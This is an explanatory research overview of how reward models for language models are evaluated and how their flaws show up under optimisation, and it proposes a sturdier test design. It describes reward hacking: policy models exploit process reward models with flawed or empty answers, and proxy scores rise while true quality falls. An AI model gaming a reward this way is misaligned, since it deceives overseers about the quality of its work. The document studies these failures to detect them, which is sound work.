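The usual evidence that a reward model tracks quality is that its scores agree with annotators' labels. This agreement is misleading if the labels share the model's bias. Suppose typicality bias leads annotators to choose a familiar but worse answer in 10% of test pairs. A reward model that tracks quality perfectly then gets 90% accuracy, while one that copies the annotators' bias gets 100%.

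A benchmark's exposure to this problem depends on how its developers decided which answers were right. For RewardBench 2's precise instructions, Malik and colleagues used programs that check whether a response obeys its constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, so familiar wording cannot affect the label. For factual accuracy, they had two language models judge each response independently, kept only the labels on which both agreed, and did spot checks themselves. This removes errors that only one model makes, but both models could mark the same popular misconception as correct.

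### Training to the test

Once a bias is well known, developers train against it, so passing the usual test becomes weaker evidence. Fein and colleagues found an example of this with length bias. For each question in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one concise and one padded. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the padded ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

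The older DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the correct answer was concise, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were instead less accurate when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the models would have passed a test that checked only for that preference.

Reward models can also be tuned to a whole benchmark. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, though choosing among four answers is also harder than choosing between two. A more specific sign is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench. For RewardBench 2, they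 took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations and checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations.

### Cases that optimisation finds

A fixed test contains only the cases that someone thought to include, whereas best-of-n selection and training favour whatever scores highest. If a reward model greatly overrates 1% of answers and a language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, there is a 47% chance that at least one is overrated. With 512 answers, the chance is 99%. A test could easily miss this flaw, yet it may determine which answer is selected for most prompts.

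Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such flaws accumulate. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and recorded both models' scores. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection it followed the formula

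gold score = d (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would normally write. α is the early gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of d inside the brackets. With imagined values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

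| Responses per prompt (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because a higher proxy score would still mean higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better within that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

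The experiment uses labels from a gold model instead of people, so it leaves out any gap between human labels and what people want. With human labels, the decline could start earlier.

### Passing a rewording test and failing in training

More recently, Tiwari and colleagues tested two process reward models, and both passed an invariance test because their scores hardly changed when solutions were merely reworded. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with process reward models' scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

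Training against the Skywork model produced one shortcut, elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against the Qwen model produced another, very short texts that avoided errors by saying little of substance. Neither is a paraphrase of an ordinary solution, so a rewording test would not have included them. A language model this small might solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence than the high scores for wrong solutions.

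### Accuracy and the results of training

Benchmark accuracy has some predictive value, but how much depends on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained against it, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different outcomes. In a larger study, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

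In reinforcement learning tests of 17 reward models, the benchmark was much less informative. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they suited the training setup. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model were trained from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts didn't match those used in reinforcement learning.

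In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative scorers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy was almost identical. When they trained the same language model against each, the reward rose in both runs. But the language model's average performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

The researchers looked for the difference in the scorers' written reasons. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. A scorer correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. The table shows the percentage of choices each scorer got right, and the percentage of those correct choices whose reasons did not match a reference explanation.

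| Benchmark | Correct choices: Qwen3-14B | Correct choices: RRM-32B | Unsound reasons: Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Across the scorers used for training, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the language model's later performance, while the share of choices that were both correct and soundly reasoned had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. A language model trained against a 14-billion-parameter scorer that had been rewarded for sound reasons as well as correct choices averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained against a scorer rewarded only for correct choices.

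These correlations seem to rest on only seven scorers, most from one family. With that few, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the scorers' reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect agreement with Gemini. A scorer's written reasons may also differ from what determined its choice. Still, the two training runs show that equally accurate scorers can differ in an important way.

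That difference can involve the familiar bias toward longer responses. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward largely by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results after training.

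Even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the scores barely separate the responses that a language model is likely to write. Suppose the language model nearly always writes A or B, and the true order from best to worst is A, B, C. A reward model that scores them 0.51, 0.50 and −1 ranks them correctly but barely favors A over B. One that scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 wrongly ranks C above B, yet it can raise the probability of A much faster. The spread of scores depends on which responses are likely, so the same reward model can suit one language model and not another. Slow improvement in training therefore doesn't prove that a score tracks nearness.

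### Removing a direction from the representation

All of these tests treat the reward model as a black box. Another approach is to change its hidden representation, which avoids rewriting each case. Fein and colleagues first look for a direction in the representation that corresponds to a property, called a probe. For length, they average the representations of padded correct answers and of concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

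p = (average h of padded answers − average h of concise answers) / length of that difference

They then remove whatever part of a new representation lies along p, before the scoring layer computes the score:

h_after = h − (p·h) p

If the score is u·h, where u holds the weights of the scoring layer, the score after removal is

u·h_after = u·h − (p·h)(u·p)

The formula shows that a model can represent a property that doesn't affect its score. Suppose h = (3, 4) and p = (0, 1), so the second number in h records length. With u = (1, 0.5), removing p lowers the score from 5 to 3. With u = (1, 0), the score is 3 before and after, because the scoring layer doesn't use length. For a score of this form, subtracting (u·p)p from u once has the same effect as removing p from each h. *HARVE* similarly corrects reward models by editing the scoring layer.

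On responses from RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the rank correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length from 0.611 to 0.067. The probe came from school mathematics, so it carried over to quite different text. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. This rise was intended, because the goal was to make length irrelevant between equally correct answers, not to bring the overall correlation to zero.

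The average accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues showed statistically that the loss was smaller than 5 points. That is a loose standard, since 5 points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

The correction also worked in best-of-64 selection. On new mathematics questions, the average size of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the penalty on hedged answers, such as those that begin "I'm not entirely sure".

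Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers tested five reward models, each on questions it answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm. This is what one would expect if the models represent agreement with right and wrong users along the same direction.

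Fein and colleagues also class reward models' preference for particular language models' styles as resistant to linear removal, because style is hard to separate from content and its effects vary between prompts. Examining a reward model's internals therefore does not yet offer a simple way to correct for this kind of similarity.

A probe can also pick up unintended changes in the texts used to build it. For example, padding an answer probably adds repetition as well as length, so the length direction may include both. The method also requires someone to name the property in advance.

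### Checking an explanation by editing the response

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to propose the properties. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer describes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher, such as dividing a process into ordered steps. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the original reward model scores both edited versions. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers used these results as preference data to train the explainer further.

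Requiring both changes gives some protection against off-target effects. Suppose the behaviour is worth e points and any rewrite by the editing model adds b points, perhaps by tidying the text. Then

change after adding = e + b, and change after removing = −e + b

The first is positive and the second negative only if e is larger than the absolute value of b. A general bonus for rewritten text therefore can't make a worthless behaviour pass. But if adding a behaviour also lengthens the response and removing it shortens it, the effect of length could still produce a pass. The double rewrites in RATE have the same problem.

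The main test used 300 new pairs with three explanations for each. For a reward model called FsfairX, 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass. Predictions of which response the reward model preferred were also more accurate with the explanations, at 91.6% against 74.6%. So the method finds real influences on the score, but about half of its explanations fail.

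The check can show that a behaviour raises the score, but not whether it should. In one reward model, the explainer found a preference for direct answers, which users probably share, and one for friendly, validating language, which may encourage flattery. He et al. used a language model to help decide which preferences were suspect. They selected six, added the preferred behaviours to rejected responses, and retrained the reward model on the resulting pairs.

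This raised its average from 70.2% to 78.7% on the benchmark from *HARVE*. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. The method could also overcorrect, like the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, because one of the six behaviours is giving numerical ranges of uncertainty, which a careful answer may need.

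### A test that answers the objections

A more convincing test would combine several of these methods. Tiwari and colleagues require a robust scorer to ignore style, penalise faulty logic, resist inputs built to inflate its score, and improve real accuracy when used in training. The design below adds safeguards for the evidence itself.

**Cross quality with nearness.** For each prompt, testers prepare a good and a bad answer, each in a near and a far version, as in the table of painkiller answers. The four scores give three results:

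- effect of quality: the average gap between good and bad answers
- effect of nearness: the average gap between near and far versions
- lost accuracy: the gap between good and bad answers in the near version, minus the same gap in the far version

All three are necessary. For the imagined reward model that scored two English answers 2 and 4 but gave both Scots versions a 3, the average effect of nearness is zero and the lost accuracy is 2 points. Testers should also include small differences in quality, since nearness outweighs those most easily.

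People who did not label the training data should rate all four answers for a stated purpose and reader, without seeing the scores. Their ratings should confirm that the near and far versions are equally good, within a margin set in advance. Where an answer key or a program can check quality, it should replace these ratings.

A reward model's preference between wordings means little if the model cannot judge the task, so testers should check that first. But they should not select prompts using the same pairs that they later reword. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of ranking a pair correctly under each wording. If testers keep only the pairs it ranked correctly, its accuracy on them is 100% before rewording and 80% afterwards. The selection causes this 20-point drop, but it looks like an effect of wording. Testers can avoid the problem by selecting prompts with a separate pair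 of answers to each, and they should report how many prompts they excluded.

Tests should hold out whole kinds of change. For example, developers could receive paraphrases and typing errors, while testers withhold translations into Scots, look-alike letters and changes of place. New examples of a familiar kind would be weaker evidence, because a model can learn to ignore that kind alone. The prompts should also be new.

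In a trial under optimisation, the language model that developers intend to train writes up to, say, 1,000 responses to each prompt. The reward model picks the response it scores highest from the first 4, 16, 64 and so on. Independent raters then assess the picks, or testers check them against an answer key. If the scores keep rising while independently assessed quality falls, the reward model has the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. Testers should also record the surprise score and length of the picks. If the picks become steadily more predictable but no better, the reward model is probably rewarding familiarity.

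A useful control would be to pick the most predictable response without the reward model, since Yu and colleagues found that selecting the most typical response could beat their reward model. Best-of-n results don't reliably carry over to reinforcement learning, so the trial should also include a short training run with the same independent checks. Developers would need to repeat the trial when they change the language model, because a reward model that works well with one may work badly with another.
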